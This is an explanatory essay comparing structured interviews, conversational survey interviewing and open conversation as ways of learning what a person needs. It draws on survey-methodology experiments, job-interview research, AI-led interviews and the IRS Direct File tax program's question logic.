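# Structured interviews and open conversation as ways to find out what a user needs

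## What structured interviews and open conversation are

In a structured interview, the designer sets the topics in advance and may also fix the wording and order of the questions. In an open conversation, the person chooses what to mention and the questioner has no set list. Tax programs, telephone triage lines and legal aid offices rely on structured interviews. AI assistants are products built on language models, which are AI systems trained on text that can hold a conversation. Most assistants rely on open conversation, so users describe their situation in their own words and in as much detail as they like. Some services use a hybrid intake, which combines prepared questions, free description, and follow-up questions that the questioner composes on the spot when an answer is unclear, unexpected or short on detail.

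Structured interviews and open conversation are both ways to learn enough about someone to help them. They differ in what they tend to miss and in how much work they require from the person answering.

### Three choices

Many definitions of "structured" require more than a list of topics. In *Key Terms in Qualitative Interviewing*, Hoffecker (2018) reserves the word for interviews with a set number of questions in a set wording and order. In the same glossary, a semi-structured interview has some standard questions and leaves room for unscripted ones, while an unstructured interview often opens with one broad question and then takes whatever direction the interviewer chooses. Definitions differ in other fields. *Diagnosing ADHD in adults in randomized controlled studies*, a psychiatry review, defines a semi-structured interview as a conversational one without ready-made questions in a definite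 order, which Hoffecker might well call "unstructured".

The labels are used inconsistently because each combines three separate choices: who sets the topics, whether the wording is fixed, and whether people pick from a list of answers, such as yes or no (a closed question), or answer in their own words (an open question). *Qualitative Research Methods in Chronic Disease* (Shelton, Philbin and Ramanadhan, 2021) separates these choices by distinguishing four types of interview instead of three. The additional type, the standardized open-ended interview, uses open questions with fixed wording in a fixed order.

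Four familiar formats make different choices:

| Format | Who sets the topics | Wording | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper form | The designer | Fixed | Mostly ticks and short entries |
| Branching script | The designer; earlier answers decide which questions apply | Fixed | Mostly from a list |
| Semi-structured interview | The designer, with room for new topics | Up to the interviewer | Free |
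| Free chat | The person | Improvised | Free |

Closed questions suit a branching script because a rule such as "if yes, go to question 12" works only when the answer is clearly yes or no. The rule fails if someone answers with a paragraph about their complicated marriage. A language model reduces the need for closed questions because it can sort such a paragraph into a category, though it may choose the wrong one.

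Many comparisons of "structured" with "open" questioning change all three choices at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Li, Tauseef and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Information Gathering by Chatbots, Questionnaires, and Humans*, came closer to isolating one of them. They recruited 45 patients at a walk-in clinic near Toronto and used the same 15 questions for all of them before the doctor's appointment, covering topics from the reason for the visit to allergies and past surgery. All the patients answered in free text. About a third got a questionnaire with fixed wording and order. Another group chatted with a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which could reword, reorder, skip or add questions. The rest chatted with a licensed health professional whom they believed to be a bot.

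The GPT-4 bot and the professionals both gathered better answers than the questionnaire because they adapted their questions and followed up on poor replies. GPT-4 followed up far less often than the professionals, particularly when an answer was unclear. Each group had only 13 to 16 patients, so these comparisons are rough. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer models may come closer to the professionals. The finding that follow-up questions help is more reliable than the finding about how far GPT-4 falls short of the professionals.

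### Circumstances and goals

An interviewer may need to learn about a person's circumstances and goals. Circumstances are facts with a right answer, such as income, age, or the date on a letter. Goals are what the person wants, which they may not have worked out yet.

Structured interviews are usually used to collect facts, and open conversation to learn about goals. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* describes qualitative interviews as a way to learn about experiences, opinions and motivations "as opposed to facts or behaviours". *AI Conversational Interviewing* (Wuttke, Lang and colleagues, 2026) notes that standardized surveys record discrete facts quickly and in a form that allows comparison between people and over time.

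Their study also has some of the nearest evidence on goals, although its subject is political opinion. In Germany, 571 people completed an AI-led interview about migration and then a conventional survey on the same subject. Supporters of two parties, the SPD and the FDP, scored fairly close together on the survey's 11-point scale, at 5.2 and about 6.5, but they emphasised different things in the interview. Social cohesion made up 19% of what SPD supporters said, compared with 9% for FDP supporters. A designer who had only the scale scores would have missed this larger difference in what the two groups emphasised.

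Wuttke and colleagues also argue, drawing on older survey research, that a list of options can give people ideas they did not have before. Like an opinion about migration, a half-formed goal cannot be checked against any record, and the way the question is asked may help to produce the answer. Conversation does not fully avoid this problem, since a follow-up question can also lead a person toward an answer.

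### Four ways of failing

Ruth, an invented tenant, wants help with her rent. She works irregular shifts at a bakery and is two months behind. Her brother has been sleeping on her sofa since spring and sometimes gives her cash. A letter from the court has sat unopened in her kitchen for a week. She has not decided whether to keep the flat or move somewhere cheaper.

The most damaging failure is probably that a relevant fact never comes up and nobody notices. The designer of the rent-assistance form may not have thought to ask about court letters. In a free chat, Ruth might write three paragraphs about the bakery and leave out the letter because she doesn't know that it matters or that it may carry a deadline. The best general argument for a list is that its designer has more experience of rent disputes than Ruth does. But a designer is unlikely to have foreseen the brother and his cash, and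 in a chat Ruth might mention him within a minute.

In the second failure, **the person misunderstands the question**. When Ruth is asked how many people live in her household, she says one because her brother is only staying for a while, but the office would have counted two. In *Background Papers*, a collection on applying cognitive science to surveys, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues divide answering into four steps: understand the question, recall the relevant facts, make a judgement if the question needs one, and choose a response. Their example is a plain factual question about whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks. Some people take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the last one, while others count back fourteen days. People also have to decide whether a telephone call to the doctor counts, and they do so by guessing what the interviewer wants to know.

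Such trouble is why survey researchers have run experiments on whether interviewers should explain questions or only read them out. An assistant can also misunderstand the user. If Ruth types that she is "a bit behind", it may think she means a few days.

The later steps can go wrong even when the question was clear. Ruth may forget a payment, misdate it, or leave out her brother's cash out of embarrassment. This can happen with either method, and nothing in a false answer shows that it is false.

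Sometimes a person's answer does not fit the options. Ruth had thirty hours of work last week and none the week before, but the form only has boxes for "employed", "self-employed" and "unemployed". *The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys* points out that everyday conversation has no such boxes; survey designers add them to make answers easy to code and to reduce a complicated belief to a single value for statistics. Fixed options do more harm when the question is about goals. If the form offers "grant", "loan" or "payment plan" and Ruth ticks "grant", the office records a wish to stay in the flat that Ruth never formed. Open conversation avoids this while Ruth is talking, but it may only postpone the problem, because the office's rules also have categories and someone or something must eventually put Ruth into one.

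Finally, **the person gives up**. *Ten simple rules for measuring the impact of workshops* observes that people commonly leave a survey unfinished when they run into a technical fault, a confusing question or another barrier. Someone alone with a form also has to find their way through it unaided, which *Best practice versus actual practice*, a paper on survey testing in medical education, adds to the usual steps of answering. Ruth, on her phone during a break, reaches a page that requires a tenancy reference number and closes the window.

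This also happens in chat, but more slowly. In the German study, typed answers grew shorter after about the tenth turn. A person can keep replying long after they have stopped telling the interviewer much, and a count of completed interviews will not show this.

Fixing some of these failures makes another worse. The designer can add questions about court letters and lodgers, and explain what "household" means. Each addition closes a gap but makes Ruth more likely to leave before the end.

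### Yardsticks

Researchers judge interviews by several measures, and a method can do well on one and badly on the next.

Coverage is the share of the relevant facts or needs that an interview brings out. To compute it, someone must first list what was relevant, which is easy for a test case with a known answer and hard for a real tenant. If ten facts bear on Ruth's case and the interview brings out seven, coverage is 70%. This is true even if the missing three include the court letter, because every fact counts equally unless the researchers weight them.

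Accuracy is agreement with known facts, and the classic way to measure it is the record check, in which researchers compare what people said with an outside source such as official records. In his contribution to Tourangeau and colleagues' collection, Kent Marquis argues that some record check designs lead to wrong conclusions about the size and direction of the errors. He also concludes that forgetting is not necessarily the main problem in health surveys. There are no such records of people's goals, so researchers often judge the quality of the answers instead. Li and colleagues, for example, graded each reply for clarity, depth, informativeness and relevance. This is a weaker test of accuracy because a clear, detailed reply can still be false.

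Burden is the time and effort it takes a person to answer questions. It can be measured by minutes, number of questions and dropout rate, but satisfaction ratings can mislead. In the study by Wuttke and colleagues, people who finished the AI interview rated it as good as or better than the survey on most points and found it more engaging. Many of them still said they would rather have the survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. The ratings also leave out everyone who quit, and people assigned to speak aloud quit most often.

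The last criterion is the quality of the resulting decision, meaning whether Ruth gets suitable help in time. This matters most to Ruth but is the hardest to measure, because it depends on the adviser and the rules as well as the interview. It also helps identify questions that were not worth asking. For example, an interview can establish Ruth's exact income when every income below some threshold leads to the same grant. The calculation of whether to ask a question therefore starts with whether the answer could change the decision.

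### The finding about job interviews

Structured interviews are well known for predicting job performance better than unstructured ones. In *The Structured Employment Interview*, Levashina, Hartwell and colleagues (2014) count twelve meta-analyses, or statistical summaries of many studies, that support this finding.

Estimates of the advantage have changed since. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reworked the older summaries in 2022 and discussed the practical consequences a year later. Their measure is the correlation between interview ratings and job performance, where 0 means the ratings do not predict performance at all and 1 means they predict it perfectly. The average for structured interviews is .42. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, give the figure for unstructured interviews as .19, half of what the standard 1998 summary reported. *Is cognitive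 ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, the field's professional society, ranks structured interviews first, just ahead of job knowledge tests at .40 and well ahead of cognitive ability tests at .31.

The old figures were too high because researchers had overcorrected for a statistical bias. Employers hire only some applicants, so a study of the people they hired covers a narrower range than the people who applied, which lowers the correlation. Researchers adjust it upwards to compensate. But they had taken the size of the adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to all the studies, about 80% of which tested existing employees. Employers had chosen those employees on other grounds, which usually narrows the range only slightly.

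Values for structured interviews vary widely around .42, with the middle 80% running from .18 to .66. The same calculation, using the standard deviation of .16 that Sackett and colleagues report, gives a range of roughly zero to .4 for unstructured interviews, so the two ranges overlap a good deal.

The use of structure in job interviews doesn't show that Ruth should get a structured interview. A job interview exists so that an assessor can judge a candidate, and much of the structure serves that purpose. Levashina and colleagues list 15 components of structure. Seven concern the questions, such as asking every applicant the same ones. The other eight concern the evaluation, such as rating scales with described levels, several interviewers, notes and training. Ruth has not asked anyone to score her against other tenants, and a better scoring scale would not help anyone find out about the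 court letter.

The studies also don't all test the same thing. Levashina and colleagues found that an interview in this literature typically uses about six components, and that limits on prompting and follow-up questions were reported for only 27% of the 104 interviews they examined. Huffcutt and Murphy, in *Structured interviews*, count up to 18 possible elements and say the varying mixture is one likely source of the wide spread. So the .42 can't be read as a score for fixed wording, let alone for closed questions.

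The comparison is closer when the office is deciding whether Ruth qualifies for a scarce grant. The office is then assessing her, and asking every applicant the same questions has an obvious appeal because fairness between applicants matters.

Hough and Oswald's explanation of the result is easier to apply to other settings than the number is. They think structured interviews do well partly because their designers tend to study the job first and then ask about what it demands, and that structure alone would not produce the same advantage. For Ruth, the equivalent would be to start with the decisions an adviser might have to make, such as an emergency payment, a reply to the court or a move, and then list the facts each decision depends on. A designer could print the list as a form or give it to a chatbot as topics to cover.

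## Survey interviewers who read a fixed script or explain the question

Interviewers for the Current Population Survey, which the US government uses to calculate the unemployment rate, ask whether a person had more than one job last week. A babysitter who works for several families may well ask whether that counts as one job or several. The survey counts it as one. The interviewer may know this from her training, but the strictest rules of survey interviewing forbid her to say so. She can repeat the question, or tell the babysitter that it means "whatever it means to you".

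Fowler and Mangione gave the best-known defence of such rules in their 1990 book *Standardized Survey Interviewing*. They want everyone to hear the same words, without unscripted comments that could bias the answer. If the babysitter gets an explanation and her neighbour does not, the two have not answered quite the same question. Fowler and Mangione also argue, as *Quantitative conversations* summarizes, that scripted interviews are shorter and need less training and less work to code the answers. They concede that a household interview needs some unscripted talk, and that a strict script can get in the way of rapport.

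Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, object that the survey interview relies on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial elements of it. When two people in a conversation understand a word differently, they usually notice and clear it up. If an interviewer isn't allowed to explain "job", each respondent has to decide what it means. The answers may then be less comparable than the identical wording suggests. Suchman and Jordan would rather standardize the meaning of a question and let interviewers use whatever words they need to convey it.

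Researchers came to call this second approach conversational interviewing. The name is slightly misleading, because the interviewer still reads each question from a set list as written and chooses her own words only afterwards. This makes it a kind of structured interview.

### A lamp and an end table

In 1997 Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad published a laboratory experiment comparing the two approaches. *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) describes the procedure in detail. Professional interviewers at a Census Bureau telephone centre in Maryland called paid volunteers in a laboratory in Washington. They asked 12 questions from three government surveys, on jobs, housing and purchases. The volunteers answered about invented people, using floor plans, job descriptions and shop receipts that the interviewers never saw. This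 ruled out forgetting and embarrassment, so a wrong answer was most likely a misunderstanding. An answer counted as right if it matched the government's own definition.

Half of each volunteer's cases were clear and half were ambiguous. One question was "Has Kelly purchased or had expenses for household furniture?" If Kelly's receipt is for an end table, the answer is clearly yes. If an otherwise identical receipt is for a floor lamp, the correct answer is no, because of how the Bureau of Labor Statistics defines furniture. Its definition includes tables, sofas, bookcases, mattresses and unfinished furniture, but excludes lamps, televisions, appliances and outdoor furniture.

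Nobody could tell from the word "furniture" that the survey excludes lamps. If a volunteer asks a strict interviewer whether a lamp counts, the interviewer tells her to use her own interpretation, and she may reasonably answer yes. A conversational interviewer would tell her that lamps don't count, and she would answer no. Her only error in answering yes is failing to guess a definition that the strict interviewer already had.

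In the plain cases, almost every answer was right under both methods. Conrad and Schober report in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* that in the doubtful cases, volunteers were right 28% of the time in strict interviews and 87% of the time in conversational ones. Summaries of the experiment often give the improvement as "almost 60%", which means percentage points, since accuracy tripled. The 28% is worse than guessing would do on a yes-or-no question because the researchers built the doubtful cases around points where the official definition differs from what people would assume.

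Conversational interviews took longer, with a median of 11.5 minutes compared with 3.4 for strict ones. A good deal of the extra talk was unnecessary, since even in plain cases, such as the end table, conversational pairs used more than four times as many words as strict pairs.

The experiment also changed two things at once, by letting the conversational interviewers explain the questions and by telling their volunteers beforehand that some words had technical definitions they should ask about. Part of the gain may come from that warning, although it could hardly have helped if the interviewers had refused to answer.

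According to Conrad's summary in *Conversational Interviewing*, he and Schober concluded that each side of the dispute is right in some circumstances. A script is enough when its words plainly fit a person's situation, but an interviewer seldom knows in advance whether they will. If the question is about furniture, for example, the next person may have bought a table, which plainly counts, or a lamp, which may not.

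### Waiting to be asked

Between a strict script and full freedom there are compromises, and some survey organizations already use them. An interviewer might explain only when someone asks, or might have to read out the official definition word for word. In 1999 Schober, Conrad and Fricker reported a test of three such compromises with the same questions and receipts. Together with the two original groups this made five methods, 55 interviewers and 109 volunteers. The median interview took this many minutes:

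| When the interviewer explains | Reads the official definition | May use her own words |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3.4 (no definition given) | – |
| Only when asked | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| Whenever it seems necessary | 7.6 | 11.5 |

On doubtful cases, the three compromises all fell between the original methods in accuracy. Interviewers who could offer an explanation unasked got more right answers than those who had to wait for a request. Freedom of wording made only a marginal difference by itself, but combining the two freedoms produced a big gain. Across the five methods, each extra minute of interviewing was associated with about seven more percentage points of accuracy. Half the cases in this test were doubtful, so an extra minute will improve accuracy less in a survey where most cases are clear, such as the purchase of a table.

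Waiting for people to ask for help fails because they often don't. When help was available, volunteers asked for it in 47% of doubtful cases and 16% of plain ones, so they had some sense of when they needed it. They still didn't ask in more than half of the doubtful cases, though some of them got an explanation before they could ask.

Official definitions can be hard to follow when read aloud because they are long, averaging about 100 words in the housing survey. In one interview, a volunteer with the babysitting case asked what "part-time" meant, and the interviewer read her several lines about definite arrangements, anticipated profits and pay in kind. The volunteer replied, "Now what was your question again?" An explanation also helps little if it leaves out the relevant part of the definition. In 46 doubtful cases, interviewers recited accurate but irrelevant parts, and only a third of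 the answers were right, little better than with no explanation.

Schober and colleagues then asked 11 other interviewers at the same centre to work as they normally did. The volunteers they interviewed got 98% of plain cases right and 36% of doubtful ones. These results were much like the strict group's, which suggests that the strict group was a fair stand-in for ordinary practice at that centre. The interviewers left the script on about a fifth of the questions, and when they did so in a doubtful case, accuracy was 79%. Because they chose when to leave the script, this comparison is less controlled than the experiment.

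### When nobody knows the true answer

In a laboratory study, researchers choose how many doubtful cases to include. *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000) examined how often people face such cases in real life. Interviewers telephoned 227 people from a national sample twice, about a week apart, and asked the same ten questions about housing and purchases each time. The first interview was strict for everyone. The second was strict for 118 people and conversational for the other 109.

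Since nobody could check whether the answers were true, the researchers counted how many changed between the two interviews. Someone who misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it again a week later and give the same wrong answer, whereas an explanation should lead to a correction. In the strict second interviews 11.0% of answers changed, which is about normal when surveys repeat their questions, compared with 21.8% in the conversational ones.

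A changed answer is not necessarily more accurate, so Conrad and Schober used a second measure, asking everyone who said yes to a purchase question to list what they had bought. In strict interviews, 57% of the listed items met the official definition, compared with 95% in conversational interviews. The two measures agree. When people in the conversational group switched from yes to no, only about a fifth of the purchases they dropped had met the definition. The 95% partly reflects the interviewers' own knowledge, because they could discuss with people what to put on the list. People who wrongly said no never gave a list, so the second measure misses their errors.

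One woman's two interviews show how an interviewer who must keep to a script can notice a respondent's doubt but be unable to resolve it. When asked how many people lived in her home, she said five, then hesitated and mentioned a sister at college who came back for the summers. The interviewer asked how many she would say lived there, and she said five again. A week later she told a different interviewer five without hesitating. That interviewer still explained that the survey doesn't count people who are away at school, and she changed her answer to four.

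She was typical in not asking. Interviewers had encouraged people to speak up at the slightest doubt, yet in the transcribed conversations people requested an explanation on only 6 of 165 questions. Interviewers volunteered the other 137 explanations, 73 of them right after reading the question. Conrad and Schober suggest that admitting confusion about an everyday word is embarrassing, and that putting the doubt into a question takes effort. Others feel no doubt because they are confident in a wrong interpretation. Three-quarters of the explanations changed nothing. Even so, the interviews took 9 minutes instead of 5, a much smaller increase than in the laboratory.

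Some interviewers waste less of this time than others. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, tested how well 16 interviewers could tell what was happening in short, garbled voice recordings. In conversational interviews, the low scorers gave a definition before the person could speak on 16% of questions, and the high scorers on 1%. The high scorers mostly waited for a sign of trouble, such as a pause or an "um". Answers changed about equally often for both groups, but the high scorers finished the ten questions in 3.0 minutes and the low scorers in 3.5.

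A few more words in the question about "moving expenses" would have prevented most of the misunderstandings it caused. Of the 139 recorded problems, 130 arose because people included their own travel or do-it-yourself costs such as truck rental. The furniture question is harder to fix because its problems involved 23 of the 26 parts of the definition, and lamps, for example, caused only 4 of about 250. That total is somewhat inflated because it includes items that people listed in only one of the two interviews, and they may just have forgotten them in the other. Still, a question that prevented every one of these misunderstandings would be as long as the definition, and everyone would have to listen to all of it.

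### Whether free interviewers give different results

The main objection to conversational interviewing is that interviewers will explain questions differently, so that answers depend on who conducts the interview. Statisticians call this interviewer variance, the part of the variation in answers that lies between interviewers. It makes a survey less precise, as if fewer people had taken part. If each interviewer conducts *m* interviews and a share ρ of the variance lies between interviewers, the usual formula for the effective sample size divides the number of interviews by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

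Differences between interviewers can severely reduce a survey's precision. In *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers*, a study in three Zambian border towns, 16 interviewers each conducted at least 60 interviews, and differences between interviewers accounted for one-sixth of the variance on average. By the formula, 960 such interviews estimate an average about as precisely as 89 independent ones would. The interviewer share was even higher for questions about violence and psychological distress. People may say more about these sensitive subjects to one interviewer than to another, so questions about bedrooms should be much less affected. *Collaborative Research*, the project description for a German experiment on this objection, notes that interviewer variance also occurs in surveys that use standardized interviewing, so scripts do not remove the problem.

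Conrad and Schober's American field study could not settle the matter because it had only five conversational interviewers. The German experiment had 60 face-to-face interviewers, four in each of 15 areas. In every area, the researchers trained two in strict interviewing and two in conversational interviewing, and randomly assigned each interviewer 120 names. They assigned names at random because an interviewer who visits only pensioners will get different answers from one who visits students, however well both work. The names came from official employment records (West 2019, *Designing Studies for Comparing Interviewer Variance Components in Two Groups*), so the researchers could check some answers against those records, which was not possible in the American study.

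*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) reports that conversational interviewing improved answer quality without substantially or frequently increasing interviewer variance. The increase in variance was significant for 5 of 55 items. Testing that many items will produce one or two significant results by chance, but with only 30 interviewers per method, the study could also have missed modest differences.

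Where variance did rise, the gain in accuracy outweighed it. Mean squared error, the usual measure of this trade-off, adds the square of the bias to the variance. In an invented example, strict interviewers get an average that is 2 hours too high with a variance of 0.5, and conversational interviewers get one that is 1 hour too high with a variance of 1.5. Their mean squared errors are 4.5 and 2.5, so the conversational method has the lower error even though its interviewers are less consistent.

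A weaker form of the objection still holds. Errors in people's answers about the longest job they had held in the past 20 years differed substantially between conversational interviewers, and West suggests that some interviewers may have applied the method unevenly and needed retraining. The ages of the people interviewed also varied between conversational interviewers, but this was because different kinds of people had agreed to take part. West implies that this variation doesn't show the interviewers were bad at measuring age.

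In *Interviewer-respondent interactions in conversational and standardized interviewing*, Mittereder, Durow and colleagues (2018) coded recordings of 111 interviews from the same experiment. The conversational interviewers did clear up confusion, but they also explained things to people who showed no sign of being confused, and they used the neutral prompts of the strict method more often than the researchers had expected. There is less evidence that interviewers mislead people than that they talk too much. In the American field study, interviewers had about an hour of training on the concepts, and 116 of the 121 definitions they gave were accurate.

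### Opinions

All of this concerns factual questions, where a survey's designers can define what counts. Hubbard and colleagues also tested opinion questions. At the end of a national telephone survey on the US economy, interviewers repeated five factual and five opinion questions to 490 people, either strictly or conversationally. On the opinion questions, 27.8% of answers changed in the conversational version and 19.7% in the strict one. On the factual questions, the figures were 9.0% and 6.8%.

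Hubbard and colleagues take the extra changes as a sign of better understanding. That inference is much weaker for opinions than for purchases, where the lists showed that people had moved toward the official definition. In an early report on the same data, *Conversational interviewing and the comprehension of opinion questions*, Hubbard, Antoun and Conrad (2012) also attribute most of the overall effect to just two of the ten questions, one on opinion and one on behaviour.

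The definitions give more cause for doubt. When interviewers asked how risky it is to drive while drowsy, they could explain that "extremely risky" meant an accident every time. Anyone who had chosen that answer to mean "very dangerous" would then have to pick another, even though their view of drowsy driving had not changed. The researchers found the same pattern after leaving this question out, but answers still changed mainly where interviewers had defined the points on the scale, and defining the subject of the question made no significant difference.

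Another question was whether people were better off than a year ago, with "better off" defined as having more money left at the end of the month. By that definition, someone who has inherited a house but now has higher bills is worse off. The definition makes this person's answer comparable with other people's, but the answer reflects less of what the person thinks. Schober and colleagues had also warned that explaining a term could bias the answer, much as a list of options can. AI interviews on political opinions, like those of Wuttke and colleagues, don't need such definitions because they ask people to explain what they mean.

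The same limit applies to goals. A rent office can tell Ruth, the tenant two months behind, whether her brother counts as part of her household, but it has no definition of what she wants.

### Fixed topics and free explanations

Which topics an AI assistant covers and how freely it explains them are separate decisions. The conversational interviewers in these experiments all worked through a fixed list, and the gains came entirely from what they could say about the items on it. A rent office that gives an assistant a list of topics could add its official definitions and let the assistant do the explaining.

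Software can already do some of this, and the evidence again favours offering help over waiting for a request. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) reviews web surveys that used links to definitions, pop-up explanations and messages triggered by long pauses, and reports more accurate answers than in surveys without them. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* (Conrad, Schober and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier work in which accuracy improved when a system offered a definition after a long silence, but not when people had to ask for one. What people are told beforehand also matters. In another of Conrad and Schober's experiments, people could click on highlighted words to see a definition, and they often did so when told they would need the definitions to answer correctly.

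In the 2015 experiment, an animated face on a screen asked 73 people the familiar questions about invented jobs and purchases. They answered more accurately when the face could discuss what a question meant. A hidden person controlled the face, so the result supports the method but is little evidence of what the software of the time could do.

Language models have since replaced the hidden person. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI interviewer that kept to the exact wording of a survey with up to 123 questions. In its first trial, it sometimes settled an unclear answer without asking. For example, if someone offered "very liberal" or "somewhat liberal" said just "liberal", it recorded "somewhat liberal" and moved on. The researchers changed it to ask which one the person meant. This is the reverse of the lamp problem, because the interviewer has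 to find out what the person's word means, but it takes the same freedom to leave the script briefly.

If an assistant asks Ruth how many people live in her household and she types "just me, my brother's only staying for a while", she has described her situation, and a good interviewer would take that as a cue to explain the definition. If she types only "1", the assistant gets no such cue. The college student's sister also gave no cue in her second interview, and the mistake came to light only because the interviewer explained the definition anyway. So the assistant should probably include a short standard explanation of the few words that people are known to get wrong, and explain other words only when someone seems unsure.

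Using one model for every tenant would also change interviewer variance. The office would no longer have 60 interviewers explaining "household" in 60 ways, although the model's wording could still vary between conversations. But if the model has the definition wrong, it may give everyone the same wrong explanation, and comparing interviewers would not reveal the error. The office would have to check the explanations against its own rules, as the researchers did with their transcripts.

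## Tax software that asks only the questions a return needs

For the 2024 and 2025 tax seasons, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ran a free website called Direct File, which prepared federal tax returns by interviewing users. Like the surveys, it had a fixed list of topics, but each answer determined which of the remaining questions it asked, so no user saw the whole list. The IRS later published the code and design records as *Direct File* (2025), so outsiders can see why a question appears or doesn't.

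### Turning tax law into questions

*Direct File and tax scope* (Given and Zucker, 2026), written by two people who worked on Direct File, describes two designs the IRS could have used for the program. The first would have copied the paper forms onto a screen. The second would have broken the official instructions into questions but left decisions such as filing status to the user. The team chose a third, slower design, which asked people only for things they could be expected to know about their own lives.

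Filing status is a single line on the tax form with five options, but choosing the right one can take well over a dozen questions. The options include Single and Head of Household, a favourable status for some people who support a child or relative at home. Direct File asked users whether they were married, who lived with them and who paid for the home, then offered only the statuses that their answers supported. It never asked "What's your filing status?", because many people cannot answer that reliably.

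The IRS's *Direct File Design Guidelines & Processes* (2025) describes how the designers chose and ordered questions. They worked with the agency's lawyers to list the information each tax rule required. Before writing a new question, they checked whether an existing one already supplied the answer or could do so with a small change. They placed questions that many benefits depend on, such as how a child is related to the user, early in the interview because one answer could remove a series of later questions. They also put easy questions before hard ones. Most people can say how long someone lived with them, but fewer can say what share of that person's living costs they paid, and the first answer may make the second question unnecessary.

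Direct File asked about rare cases last. For example, one rule helps couples claim child care costs when one of them earned very little while studying full time or unable to care for themselves. Direct File asked about months of study or incapacity only if the couple were filing jointly, already qualified for the child care credit, and had care costs above the lower earner's income.

The IRS (2024) counted a question as relevant if its answer could change an entry on the tax return. This is a strict version of the test in the first section, which was whether an answer could change the decision.

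### The fact graph

To apply that test, a program has to work out what follows from incomplete answers. Direct File did this with a "fact graph", a network of facts connected by rules. The IRS's *Tax Logic*, a guide for the program's engineers, distinguishes writable facts, which the user enters, from derived facts, which the program calculates. If a user says a babysitter was not her household employee, a rule ticks the "No" box on the child care form. Other rules combine dozens of facts.

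A fact can also be incomplete, meaning the program does not have it yet. Engineers could give an incomplete fact a placeholder value, but it still counted as incomplete until the user answered. Without this distinction, a program could treat its own default as the user's answer.

Thomas, Given and Zucker (2026), in *Direct File, fact graph, and a new way of building civic technology*, explain the logic with the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for people with low earnings that is larger for those with children. Two of its tests for a child are, in simplified form:

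- **Age:** the child is under 19, *or* is under 24 and a full-time student, *or* is entirely disabled.
- **Residence:** the child lived with the person claiming the credit.

The child must pass both. An "or" is settled as soon as one part is true, and an "and" as soon as one part is false, whatever the missing facts turn out to be. The program can therefore stop asking before it knows everything:

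| What the parent has said | Age test | What this credit still requires |
|---|---|---|
| The child is 17 | Passed | Residence |
| The child is 22 | Undecided | Student status or disability, and residence |
| The child is 22 and a full-time student | Passed | Residence |
| The child is 22, not a student and not disabled | Failed | Nothing |
| The child is 22 and did not live with the parent | Undecided | Nothing |

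In the last row, the parent never says whether the child was a student, because the return doesn't need that information. If the parent later corrects a mistyped birth year, changing the child's age from 17 to 22, the program brings back the student question.

Tax software can skip a question only if no other rule needs the answer. This happens less often than one might expect, because US tax law defines a "child" differently for the Earned Income Tax Credit, the Child Tax Credit, the child care credit and Head of Household status.

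Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the team still specified much of the interview's on-screen content by hand, and they would have liked the graph to control more of it.

### A parent with one child

The IRS (2024) lists every screen that one invented taxpayer would see. She is unmarried, has a job, and lives with her five-year-old and no other family.

An unmarried user first answers questions about herself, such as whether she was a student and whether anyone else could claim her as a dependent. In the section on spouses, she answers only one question, about her marital status on 31 December. A married user might also answer questions about whether the couple lived together, for how long, and whether they had a written separation agreement.

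About twenty screens then cover the child's date of birth and relationship to her, how long the two lived together, whether another parent is involved, and whether she paid to keep up the home. None asks whether the five-year-old is a full-time student. At this stage, the program asks only whether the child has a Social Security number. It asks for the number itself only after establishing that the child qualifies.

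At the end of this part, Direct File tells her that Head of Household is her best filing status and asks her to confirm it. She can choose another status she qualifies for. After she enters her wages, the program also finds that she qualifies for the Child Tax Credit and the Earned Income Tax Credit. It draws these legal conclusions from the facts she supplied about her home and her job.

### Why tax suits a script

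Tax software can follow a complete script because the law fixes which facts matter and the output is a form with a known set of lines. It can also assume that the user wants a correct return with every benefit she is entitled to. Ruth, the tenant who is behind with her rent, has not decided whether to keep her flat, and until she does, no rule can determine which facts about her are relevant.

Even tax rules were not ready to be coded. Given and Zucker report that the team had to take new legal questions to the IRS's lawyers and found contradictions in existing guidance. US law treats people as turning 65 on the day before their birthday for some purposes and on the birthday itself for others. The team also found a section of one form that nobody needed, and the IRS removed it. A designer who writes a script for a less regulated subject would have to settle many more such points without a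 lawyer's ruling.

### Outside the script

The most visible drawback of this approach was the number of people it could not serve. According to Given and Zucker, Direct File covered about 21% of taxpayers in participating states in 2024 and 29% in 2025. It did not support self-employment income, for instance, or people who had lived in two states during the year. Dozens of small exclusions mattered as much as the large ones. Given and Zucker also report that the 2025 version needed roughly twice as many screens as the first to cover about 30% more taxpayers. One addition, a credit for elderly and disabled people, applied to 24 of the program's 301,085 users. The team included it partly because a notice that the credit was unsupported might have led elderly and disabled people to think they could not use Direct File at all.

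Direct File had a short eligibility checker to turn ineligible people away before they began, but users often didn't read it because it didn't feel like part of the tax return. A longer version would have driven more of them away. The program therefore had "knockout" screens inside the interview, which told people partway through that they would have to file some other way.

In 2024 Direct File accepted Social Security benefits but not most other retirement income, and some retirees stayed in the program by wrongly entering their pensions as Social Security, which the law taxes differently. In a conversation, they could have asked where a pension goes, but in the scripted interview they found a box that seemed nearly right. Adding a question could also cause problems. When the 2025 version began asking about contributions to individual retirement accounts, it turned away some people whose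 contributions made no difference to their tax.

### Questions that need judgement

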